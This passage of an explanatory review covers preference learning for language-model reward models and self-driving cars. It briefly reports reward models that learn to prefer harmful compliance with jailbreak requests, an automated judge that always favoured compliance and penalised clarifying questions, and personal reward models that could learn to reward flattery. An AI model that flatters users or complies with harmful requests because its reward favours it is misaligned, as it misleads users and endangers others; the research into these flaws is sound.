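The participants wrote only about 40 words each, so the percentages show what came to mind. People who did not mention truthfulness may still want it. Two researchers who coded the same answers also agreed only moderately. The differences in meaning are better supported than the exact percentages because the differences appear in people's own words.

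Chen and colleagues checked whether PRISM participants' stated priorities matched their ratings. People who placed a higher priority on a quality such as factual accuracy did not reliably rate answers higher for having the text features the researchers used to measure it, such as numbers and names. They did give higher ratings to answers from models that other participants saw as strong on that quality, so part of the mismatch came from how the researchers had measured each quality.

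Participants also tended to see longer answers as more factual, so a rater trying to reward accuracy may end up rewarding length. People's specific requests were a better guide to how they weighed length than their general priorities were. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. OpenAI's CoVal dataset contains prompt-specific criteria, written by members of the public, that record why people might prefer one response to another. OpenAI cautions that such criteria can be incomplete or ambiguous.

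### How wants change between settings

Asking people for their reasons is expensive, and most existing datasets contain only choices. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a way to find readable patterns in those choices without deciding in advance what to look for. It has three steps:

1. A program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using a few features from a set of 32.
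2. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is especially strong and describes it in plain words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers keep a description only if it also matches the feature in other pairs.
3. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The researchers applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. In the dataset where some raters had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one feature active in the pair being compared, compared with 33% for random features. The features are therefore useful clues, but they correlate with people's choices and may not cause them.

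Some preferences were common across datasets, such as for direct answers with clear structure, but others reversed. Flippant jokes helped an answer win on Reddit and in Chatbot Arena but counted against it in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Chatbot Arena's users liked an informal tone, while PRISM's participants disliked it. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, while in Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. Developers often mix such datasets for training, so the training may both reward and penalise the same behaviour.

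The votes against refusals made a reward model worse at picking safe answers. Movva and colleagues trained the model on Chatbot Arena data, and it picked the safe answer out of four only 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected by chance. After they reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, it did so 46.2% of the time, with no measurable loss on the other tests. The researchers decided that safety should outweigh those users' votes, a judgment they could not have drawn from the votes themselves.

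The answers in a dataset also limit which disagreements can appear, because raters cannot show that they disagree about a view if every answer takes it. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction to start a conversation about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone and in whether they engaged with the topic at all. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model told to express diverse values, and they differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

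In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The raters probably didn't object to sustainability itself, since three-quarters of them described their politics as centre or left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the request. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic in conversations where it is relevant.

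Raters differed even within a single setting. In Community Alignment, raters as a group strongly preferred lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimated that 18% of individuals preferred paragraphs. No other feature divided people as much. This result, which came from different data and a different method, supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that format is a common cause of disagreement.

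### How reward models handle divided pairs

When raters are divided, a reward model could indicate that neither answer is a clear winner by giving both similar rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this by training them on each dataset, using either the majority vote or every rater's verdict, and evaluating them on 500 other pairs.

One model, trained on combined ratings, predicted the 1-to-5 scores in HelpSteer2. When raters agreed on a winner, its predicted scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average. When raters strongly preferred opposite answers, the average difference was still 1.34 points. It was 0.86 when most raters had called the pair a tie. A language model trained on these scores would therefore be rewarded almost as much for writing one side's preferred answer as for writing an answer everybody preferred.

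The researchers then trained reward models to predict a range of opinions about each answer. One version predicts an average reward, μ, and a spread, σ, which is larger when people are likely to disagree. For answers A and B, it calculates:

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

A lower result means raters are more likely to disagree about the pair, and λ sets how much weight the spreads get. With λ = 1, suppose the average rewards differ by 1. If both spreads are 0.2, the result is 1 − (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.6, but if both are 1, it is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1. An ordinary reward model would give the same difference of 1 in both cases. Another version predicts how likely raters are to give an answer each score from 1 to 5, and classifies the answer as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely.

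The table shows how often each model predicted a rater's choice and how well it detected strongly divided pairs. The detection score is the chance that the model ranks a random divided pair as more divided than a random pair that raters agreed on, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Correct choices, MultiPref | Correct choices, HelpSteer2 | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 |
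|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority votes | 66.3% | 68.3% | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Bradley–Terry, every rater's verdict | 64.8% | 67.8% | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Average and spread | 66.4% | 68.4% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Chance of each score from 1 to 5 | – | 65.9% | – | 0.65 |

The best new model on each dataset scored about 0.16 higher at detecting divided pairs than the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes, with little or no loss of accuracy. Training the Bradley–Terry model on every rater's verdict did not help, because it still had to summarise each answer in one number. But even a model that scores 0.65 ranks the wrong pair as more divided about a third of the time. Developers could use it to choose pairs for people to check, but not to identify divided pairs reliably.

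Summarizing raters' scores with a single average and spread treats them as a bell curve, which fits poorly when half the raters love an answer and half hate it. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that scores often form separate clusters like these, and proposed a reward model that can predict a distribution with several peaks. The model predicted several peaks more often for answers that people disagreed about more.

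Language models that judge answers have the same difficulty. Zhang and colleagues found that a judge picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs on which raters disagreed and in 73% of those on which they agreed. They also used their own reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test that uses a language model to score answers to real users' requests. In 21 of them, some answers complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred those that complied. In six others, a model had asked what an unclear request meant, and the judge marked it down in five of them.

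## What a reward model learns from people who disagree

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number, so when raters want different things, training has to turn their disagreement into a single ranking. The rule for doing this comes with the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers rarely choose it themselves. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the formula amounts to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

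Hidden context is information that affects people's feedback but never reaches the model. An answer a has the value u(a, z) to the person judging it, where z is the hidden context. This can be the rater's identity, or information the rater has but the model lacks, such as the day of the week. It can also be the rater's instructions, as in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where raters picked the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. A rater's momentary slip also counts as hidden context. The reward model learns only from how often one answer beats another in the mixture of all these cases.

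### How training counts votes

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on unlimited data, with every pair of answers compared equally often, ranks the answers by their average chance of winning a comparison. The Borda count, a voting method that gives a candidate one point for each rival a voter ranks lower, produces the same order.

The result follows because the best-fitting model predicts the same number of wins for each answer as the data show. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance of beating any given opponent, so the order of the rewards has to match the order of the win totals. Developers often add a penalty on large rewards, but this does not change the order.

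The paper's example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content. The values below are invented to show the effect.

| | Aid information | Other content |
|---|---|---|
| Value to higher-income users (80%) | 0 | 1 |
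| Value to lower-income users (20%) | 10 | 0 |
| Average value | 2 | 0.8 |
| Share of comparisons won | 20% | 80% |

The aid information is worth more on average, because the students who need it gain so much. But it loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it ln 4, or about 1.39 points, below the other content. The chatbot therefore learns to leave it out. Collecting more comparisons from the same users wouldn't close that gap.

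The Borda count is not the same as majority rule, and it can overrule a majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Value to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average value | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average share of comparisons won | 60% | 65% | 25% |

A has the highest average value, and 60% of people prefer it to B. B still gets the highest reward because it wins 90% of its comparisons with C, which more than makes up for losing 60% of those with A.

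Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that ranking answers by wins and ranking them by average value give the same order if hidden context adds the same kind of random error to every answer's value. Pooling people's choices therefore does little harm when they want the same thing and sometimes make mistakes. It can produce the wrong ranking when an answer matters far more to some people than to others.

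An answer's share of wins also depends on its opponents. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) showed in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that DPO follows the same voting rule, and that its ranking can change when some answers appear more often in the dataset. In one example, half of users value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average value. Training ranks it above the first when the third answer makes up 2% of the dataset, but below the first when the third makes up 4%. Pukdee and colleagues' example of this problem involved circular preferences, but here each group has a consistent ranking.

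To see how often this could happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated how much different groups liked each option. Changing how often the options appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions, and the top option for 136 of them.

The rule can also favour compromises that nobody likes much. Suppose a third of users value a long summary at 4 points, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short, and the rest value a medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points, and medium ones average 1. But if users choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons, slightly more than either of the others, so it gets the highest reward.

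As in other elections, raters can gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose 60 raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40 prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone answers honestly, A wins 80% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70%, and C wins none. If the 40 raters pretend to prefer C to A, A's average falls to 60% and B comes first. Hired raters have little reason to do this, and one person can hardly change a large dataset. But an organised group of users with a stake in a chatbot's answers might change the ranking.

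### The case for counting votes

The alternative of averaging how much people value each answer requires numbers that comparisons don't contain. Suppose answer A is worth 0 to everyone, and half of people prefer answer B. If B is worth 3 to its supporters and −1 to everyone else, its average value is 1, so B is better. If B is worth 1 to its supporters and −3 to everyone else, its average is −1, so A is better. People who never err would make the same choices in both cases, so no method could tell from those choices which answer has the higher average. Shirali and colleagues proved a similar result for people who make mistakes, as long as the data is anonymous.

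Even with richer data, averaging different people's values requires putting them on one scale. Making the higher-income students' values 20 times as large would change nobody's preferred option, but the average would then favour the other content by 16 to 2. Shirali and colleagues deal with this by assuming that everyone's choices follow the same formula with the same amount of noise, so that more consistent choices indicate stronger preferences. A careful rater would then count for more than a hasty one who cares just as much.

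Counting votes gives every choice the same weight, which makes sense when there is no reliable way to compare how much people care. It also limits the influence of small groups with extreme preferences, which is bad for the lower-income students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

They also found a technical reason to use the Borda count. Many voting rules give each answer points for its place in each person's ranking, but the Borda count is the only such rule that developers can calculate from the share of comparisons each answer wins. Suppose one rater ranks three answers B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B. The raters split one to one on every pair. They would also split one to one on every pair if their rankings were A, B, C and C, B, A, but then A would have a first-place vote and B would have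 none, the reverse of the first case. Comparisons alone therefore can't show how many first-place votes an answer has.

Developers who dislike the Borda count could train a model to predict the result of each comparison and then apply a different rule to its predictions. For example, they could rank each answer by how many others it beats by a majority. In the three-answer example above, this would put A first. It would not help the students who need aid information, because the answer that gives it still loses 80 to 20.

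Shirali and colleagues prefer the average because it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices about the level of each person's rewards. Adding 100 to all of one person's rewards doesn't change how the answers rank by average. But it could change the result under a rule that picks the best answer for whoever is worst off, because a different person might appear to be worst off. They acknowledge that choosing a rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

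### What an even split can mean

Developers need to know why raters disagree before choosing a remedy. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) considers three explanations. Raters may be inconsistent (noise), have stable but different preferences (lasting disagreement), or prefer neither answer and choose one only because the form requires it. The paper proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish between these explanations.

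In the extreme cases below, choices split evenly between A and B, and two different raters disagree half the time.

| What lies behind the split | Two different raters disagree | The same rater, asked twice, gives different answers | Choose "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: everyone leans towards A or B at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Lasting disagreement: half always prefer A and half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
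| "Neither": nobody has a preference, so everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking raters the same question twice reveals lasting disagreement between them, and adding a "neither" button shows how many have no preference. Researchers need both methods to distinguish lasting disagreement, lack of preference and rater error.

Saravanan and colleagues also give a formula for mixtures of these cases. It measures lasting disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1:

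lasting disagreement = 2 × (disagreement between different raters − disagreement between one rater's two answers)

For the second row of the table, the formula gives 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1. If different raters disagree 40% of the time and the same rater gives different answers 30% of the time, it gives 2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.2. The formula is a precise way to compare how often raters disagree with each other and with themselves, but most preference datasets don't allow that comparison.

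An uneven split is ambiguous too. If A wins 70% of comparisons, as many as 60% of the responses could be "neither". The other 40% would be real choices of A, and half of the 60% would be for A by chance, giving 40% + 30% = 70%.

Each explanation calls for a different response. More judgements of the same pair would help with noise, because random errors tend to cancel out. Lasting disagreement is a reason to treat people differently, and a large share of "neither" answers is a reason to ask for more information. In the paper's simulations, using anonymous choices to pick the right response worked little better than guessing. Adding either repeated judgements or a "neither" option identified some of the cases, but reliably identifying all three required both.

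These tests used synthetic data that followed the theory's assumptions. One assumption is that a rater's two answers are independent. In practice, people may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make noise look like lasting disagreement. Even real lasting disagreement need not come from different values, since raters may consistently interpret "helpful" in different ways.

A firm diagnosis could also require a lot of data. Suppose a developer wants to be 95% sure of classifying one pair of answers correctly, and the pair's levels of lasting disagreement and "neither" responses are at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. The paper's guarantee then requires about 61,000 anonymous choices, 15,000 repeated judgements and 960 judgements with a "neither" option. The simulations used far less data, with 512 anonymous choices per pair and at most 64 judgements of each of the other two kinds.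 But developers rarely have even that many judgements of one pair, so they would probably have to combine data from similar pairs.

### Learning a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning*, which gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one. It needs no extra data. One version predicts an average reward, μ, and a spread, σ, as in the reward models that Zhang and colleagues used to detect divided pairs. It then calculates:

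P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the averages differ by 1, the formula predicts that nearly everyone picks A when both spreads are 0.2, and that 76% do when both spreads are 1. Another version predicts the chance of each of ten possible rewards.

The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF. The hidden context was whether annotators had been told to judge helpfulness or harmlessness. In the original data, a model could predict the instruction from the prompt, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to get a harmful answer. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the comparisons according to the opposite instruction.

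They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. One answer in each pair was safe and the other harmful. The new models could rank answers either by their average reward or by a cautious score, which is the level that an answer's reward has only a 1% chance of falling below.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Picked the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts |
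|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Chance of each reward | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Chance of each reward, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious score. When the new models ranked answers by average reward, they preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary model did. In one case, a user asked for a Wikipedia article about the tools for cutting down a stop sign. The article had a higher average reward than a refusal. But it also had a wider spread, because it was both helpful and harmful, so the cautious score ranked the refusal first.

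The ranges also help detect hidden context across a whole dataset. When the researchers trained the average-and-spread model on helpfulness data, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in rewards. The figure was 77% for harmlessness data, but only 53% for the combined data. A developer who didn't know about the two instructions could have taken the drop as a warning of hidden context.

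The experiment compared reward models and did not train a chatbot on them, so the effect on a finished chatbot could be smaller or larger. The cautious score makes sense when one serious objection should rule an answer out, as with harmful requests, but it could also penalise an answer because some people dislike its style. The average-and-spread model would not help the students who need aid information either. The answer with that information loses 80% of comparisons, so the formula gives it the lower average whatever the spreads are. A wide spread also doesn't show whether the raters were inconsistent or had lasting differences, because the model learns the spread from the same anonymous choices.

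### Learning about types of user

Other remedies use information about who made each choice. A simple one gives less weight to unreliable raters, as Hosseini and colleagues do with their trust values. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that people may be reliable on some topics but not others, and describes models that allow for this. But these models assume that all raters share one set of rewards, so they treat a difference in taste as a difference in reliability.

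Shirali and colleagues instead divide people into types, each with its own rewards, and aim for the answer with the highest average reward across the types. At a minimum, they need to know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. If some people usually pick the longer answer and others usually pick the shorter one, these linked pairs reveal a lasting difference that unlinked choices would hide. The method uses the links to estimate how much rewards vary between people, then adjusts DPO to allow for this variation. In a small simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the adjusted version moved towards the answers with the highest average reward.

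A more demanding method asks one person of each type to judge every pair and uses only the pairs on which they all agree. Suppose A is 3 points better than B for one type and 1 point worse for the other, so it is 1 point better on average. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts the following choices:

- The first type picks A 95.3% of the time and the second type picks it 26.9% of the time, so both pick A 25.6% of the time.
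- Both pick B 3.5% of the time.
- When the two agree, they therefore pick A 88% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of 2.
- Dividing by the number of types gives the correct average difference of 1.

Anonymous data would mix the two types' choices, so A would win 61% of the time and appear only 0.45 points better.

This method discards every disagreement. Shirali and colleagues proved that with more than three types, any method of this kind that trains a language model directly on the choices must also discard every disagreement to learn the correct average. They suggest training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the scores, and using the averages to relabel the comparisons. This makes better use of the data but requires training and storing several models.

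To test the method on language models, the researchers used HH-RLHF to simulate choices by three types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model ranked answers the same way as the three types' average reward 89.6% of the time, compared with 93.9% for the new method. For models trained directly on comparisons, the new method raised the figure from 67.4% to 71.7%. But whenever the simulated users disagreed about a pair, the researchers sampled their choices again until all three agreed. People with firm preferences might never agree, so the method could need much more data in practice, or have no usable data for some pairs.

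A developer also has to find out what types exist. Shirali and colleagues suggest using questionnaires. The college chatbot, for example, could ask about family income, the difference that matters for financial aid. This would be harder for a general chatbot, since people may differ in ways that no questionnaire covers.

### Personal reward models

Personal reward models learn each user's preferences separately. They usually need a lasting identifier or a log of the user's past interactions, as *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes, so a company has to keep data about each person. A user may also have to make some comparisons before the model is useful.

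*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that the benefit can be very small. The researchers trained reward models that add a personal adjustment to a set of shared preferences, so they could remove the adjustments and measure how much accuracy was lost. They used two datasets of real people's choices, PRISM and Community Alignment.

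In a sample of 200 Community Alignment users, a general reward model predicted 64% of new choices correctly. Learning the group's shared preferences raised this to about 67%, but the personal adjustments changed it by less than 0.1 percentage points and did not help even for users with at least 250 comparisons each. For 60 new users, adapting the model with five comparisons per person made it 1.2 points less accurate than the shared model, and adapting it with 50 made it no more accurate. The personal adjustments did not reliably improve accuracy in PRISM either, though that dataset has far less data per person.

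The method can find strong personal preferences when they exist. The researchers created 60 artificial users, many of whom wanted opposite things. A shared model predicted 52% of their choices, while personal models predicted 91%. When the researchers added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, the method's accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. These results don't rule out weaker preferences in the real data, or preferences that the method represents badly.

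The results also cast doubt on some earlier gains. LoRe, a 2025 method for building personal reward models, predicted 99.5% of the choices in its training data but only 61% of new ones, worse than the general model did. A bug in the released code had affected the higher accuracies that LoRe's developers published.

These results are compatible with the differences in taste over length and format that other researchers found in the same two datasets. People can differ in how much they value length or format and still choose the same answer most of the time, especially when one answer is better in other ways.

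Tests that ask users to make new choices have been more encouraging. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) recruited 960 people for a food task and a visual task. Participants made a fixed number of comparisons, some following an assigned persona and others their own tastes. The method's gains with simulated users carried over to these participants. People's tastes may differ more in such tasks than in answers to typical chatbot questions.

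Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, blend several models, each trained to maximise a different reward, using weights inferred from a user's comparisons. This avoids training a new model for every user. The method also estimates the uncertainty in these weights. In simulations that followed its assumptions, its 90% ranges contained the true weights 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons. In tests with six pairs of simulated users, each user preferred the blend fitted to their own feedback, and a small trial with people showed the same pattern.

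Judging whether an answer suits a particular person is also hard. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) found that several reward models' scores for personalised answers correlated with human ratings at only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Strong language models acting as judges did about as well. Even trained raters agreed with each other only moderately, so the best judge is probably the user the answer is meant for.

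### When personalising preserves a user's mistakes

But users are not always good judges of what they need, and a personal reward model learns from whatever a user chooses, including their mistakes. For example, a model trained only on the choices of the PRISM participant who dismissed correct replies about COVID vaccines as propaganda could learn to score correct replies lower, and the participant would then see fewer of them. In a pooled dataset, other people's choices could outweigh theirs. Similarly, a personal model for a user who rewards flattery could learn to score flattering replies higher.

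For this reason, Shirali and colleagues note that a single model for everyone may be better where a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. But a shared model can learn mistakes, such as treating longer answers as more accurate, and ignore a minority's real needs, as in the student-aid example.

A developer could reduce the risk by personalising only some aspects of an answer. The college chatbot could learn which students want aid information and how much detail they prefer, while the same standard of correctness applies to everyone. The developer would still have to decide which choices express a preference and which are mistakes, because behaviour alone is not enough to tell them apart, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed.

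## How self-driving cars learn how passengers want to be driven

Self-driving cars raise the same problem of telling preferences from mistakes. A car can reach its destination safely whether it follows the car in front closely or hangs back, and whether it brakes early or late. Developers often assume that people want a car to drive as they do, so they record a person's driving and train the car to match it. But someone may follow too closely out of habit, and may want something different as a passenger.

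### Matching a driver's habits

Abbeel and Ng's 2004 method learns a driving style by finding weights for features such as speed and *headway*, the gap to the car in front. It has three steps:

1. Start with any way of driving, and measure the average of each feature for the car and for the human driver. The averages give slightly less weight to later moments.
2. Find the weights that put the driver's score above that of every attempt so far by the widest margin. The squares of the weights may add up to no more than 1, or the margin could grow without limit.
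3. Find the best way for the car to drive under those weights, measure its averages, and return to step 2. Stop when no weights give the driver more than a tiny lead.

Suppose speed and headway both run from 0 to 1. The first search gives weights of −0.6 for speed and 0.8 for headway, and the second gives 0.71 for each.

| | Speed | Headway | Score under the first weights | Score under the second weights |
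|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Car's first attempt | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Car's second attempt | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

On its first attempt, the car drives faster than the driver and follows more closely, so the first weights penalise speed and reward a larger gap. The car then overcorrects and drives too slowly, far behind the traffic. The second weights score the driver above both attempts, so the car's next attempt has to combine a reasonable speed with a reasonable gap.

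Once the car's averages match the driver's, both earn the same reward under any weights, including the driver's real ones. The method therefore doesn't need to find the real weights, and Abbeel and Ng say it may not.

Researchers tested the method on a simulated highway, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. In the most careful style, the demonstrator spent 60% of the time in the right lane and 20% in the middle lane, and the trained car spent 60% and 23% of its time in those lanes. In another style, the demonstrator hit as many cars as possible, and the trained car did the same, because the method copies what the driver does whether or not a passenger would want it.

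### Whether people want a car that drives like them

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested the assumption behind such methods. They asked 15 students to drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, the students rode as passengers through several of the same traffic situations. They experienced four driving styles in each: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another participant's and their own.

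The researchers did not tell participants that one of the styles was the participant's own, and disguised it by changing the scenery and the order of the tasks. In a pilot study, some people had recognised their own driving from jerks caused by the simulator's controls, so the researchers adjusted the brake and steering and smoothed the recordings. Participants rated each style on a seven-point scale for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers also gave each drive a defensiveness score, based on measures such as headway, braking distance and speed in turns.

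Nine of the 15 participants preferred a driving style other than their own in at least one of the four test tasks. Overall, participants preferred styles that were significantly more defensive than their own. This fits earlier research in which people wanted lower speeds when they were not in control of the car.

Most participants thought they were choosing their own driving style. In each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their real one. The defensiveness of the style people preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their real style was only 0.40. One participant complained about a replay of their own driving: "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

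A developer who asked these people whether a car should drive like them might therefore hear "yes" and then give them a style they disliked. Basu and colleagues conclude that demonstrations alone are not enough, because people can easily show how they drive but may not be able to show how they want to be driven.

The evidence for a more defensive preference is limited. All the participants were students, and 12 of the 15 were aged 18 to 24. The simulator did not move, so they could not feel the car accelerate or brake. They chose the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted. The main statistical test used about 60 pairs of scores from the 15 people. Scores from the same person are not independent, so the result is less certain than the test suggests.

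The preference also varied by task. The difference was clear in only two of the four tasks, a lane change with a fast car approaching and a left turn at traffic lights. In another task, several participants preferred the defensive car even though it left less room than they had, so their preferred style there was more aggressive than their own.

Other studies have found the opposite, that drivers prefer a style like their own. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026) cite two of them, by Griesche and colleagues (2016) and by Ma and Zhang (2021), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*. Until better evidence settles the matter, a developer can treat a person's own driving as a first guess at how they want to be driven and correct it with feedback from rides.

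### Choosing which drives to compare

People can give feedback by comparing two drives as passengers. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses comparisons partly because some manoeuvres are hard for people to demonstrate. Its system learns how much weight a person puts on each feature of the driving. It generates each pair of drives itself, using a model of how the car moves and what other road users do.

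Some comparisons are much more useful than others. Suppose 100 sets of weights are still possible, all equally likely, and the person never makes a mistake. The system can check which drive each set gives a higher score before it asks the person to choose.

| Pair of drives | Sets that favour A | Sets that favour B | Ruled out if the person picks A | Ruled out if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
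| A overtakes a tractor, B follows it for ten minutes | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| A follows a car at one second, B at two seconds | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The question about the tractor might rule out 90 of the 100 sets, but it will probably rule out only 10. The question about headway is certain to rule out 50. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) explains that Sadigh and colleagues' rule is to pick the question whose less informative answer rules out the most sets, which here is the question about headway. If every question halved the possibilities, seven questions would be enough to reduce 100 sets to one.

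Real people make mistakes, so the system lowers the probability of a set of weights instead of ruling it out. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a set that gave the person's choice a 73% chance keeps 73% of its probability, and one that gave it a 27% chance keeps 27%. The system then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 100%.

In a simulated driving task, Sadigh and colleagues' system learned the right weights faster than methods that did not choose their questions or could not generate new drives. They also tried it with real people. But the system's rule for choosing questions can fail when combined with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the two drives are identical, every set of weights gives each answer a 50% chance, so either answer removes half the probability. No question is guaranteed to remove more than that, so this useless question scores as highly as the best one.

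*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) therefore picks the pair of drives with the highest *mutual information*, which is how much the person's answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. It cites earlier work in which this method gave consistently better results. A pair of identical drives has zero mutual information. Mutual information is highest when each set of weights firmly predicts an answer but different sets predict different answers. Such questions are also easier to answer, because a person with any of those preferences would find one drive clearly better.

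An informative question can still be unrealistic. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) shows a pair of generated drives that would reveal how a person feels about collisions and staying in lane, although no sensible driver would follow either path. It addresses this by showing people only drives that would be the best choice under some possible set of weights. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) found that several methods of this type are highly vulnerable to wrong answers and can learn only weighted sums of features chosen in advance. If a passenger cares about something the developer left out, such as the view, these methods cannot learn it, whatever questions the passenger answers.

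### Scoring a planned path

Developers also need people's judgements to test a car after it has learned to drive. A common test measures the average distance between the path a car plans and the path in a recorded drive, and a smaller distance counts as a better result.

But a recording shows only one of several reasonable responses. Suppose a box falls from a truck and the recorded driver swerves around it. A car that plans to brake safely in its lane would score badly because it would end up many metres behind the recorded driver. A car that plans to swerve one metre less than the driver did would score well, even though it would hit the box.

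Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOD-E2E*, propose a different measure for Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis. They collected 4,021 clips of rare situations, such as animals on the road or cyclists losing control. For each rated clip, a computer generated possible paths, and trained raters picked three, including at least one good one. Each path started with 10 points. Raters took off 2 points for each problem with safety, traffic law or reaction time, and 1 point for unnecessary braking or inefficient driving. They could take off more when a path had several problems.

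The *Rater Feedback Score* grades a new plan by how close it comes to these three paths after three seconds and after five. At each moment, every rated path gives the plan a score:

score = s × 0.1^(e − 1) if e is above 1, and s otherwise

Here s is the raters' score for the path, and e is the plan's distance from it divided by the distance allowed. At speeds above about 40 km/h, the allowed distance is 4 metres lengthwise and 1 metre sideways after three seconds, and 7.2 and 1.8 metres after five. These distances are smaller at lower speeds. The formula uses the larger of the lengthwise and sideways values of e. Only the highest of the plan's three scores counts at each moment, and the final result is the average of the two moments, with a minimum of 4.

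Suppose a fast car plans to drive 1.5 metres to the side of a path that raters gave 10, and far from the other two rated paths. After three seconds, e is 1.5, so the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5, or 3.2. After five seconds, 1.5 metres is within the limit, so the score is 10. The average is 6.6.

Among 19 models that other teams submitted, Xu and colleagues found only a mild link between the Rater Feedback Score and the distance from the recorded drive. One model had one of the smallest distances but scored much lower than most. The choice of measure also matters in training. Poutine, which its developers trained to raise the Rater Feedback Score, reached 7.99, while AutoVLA, which its developers rewarded for staying close to recorded drives, reached 7.56. This gap does not show how much better Poutine drove, because the two models used different training data and Poutine was trained on the same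 measure that the test used.

The new score also has a flaw, because a sensible plan that resembles none of the three rated paths gets a 4, the same as a dangerous one. The raters followed a checklist for good driving, so the score shows whether trained raters would approve of a path but gives little information about which of two good paths a particular passenger would enjoy more.

### Learning from the pedals

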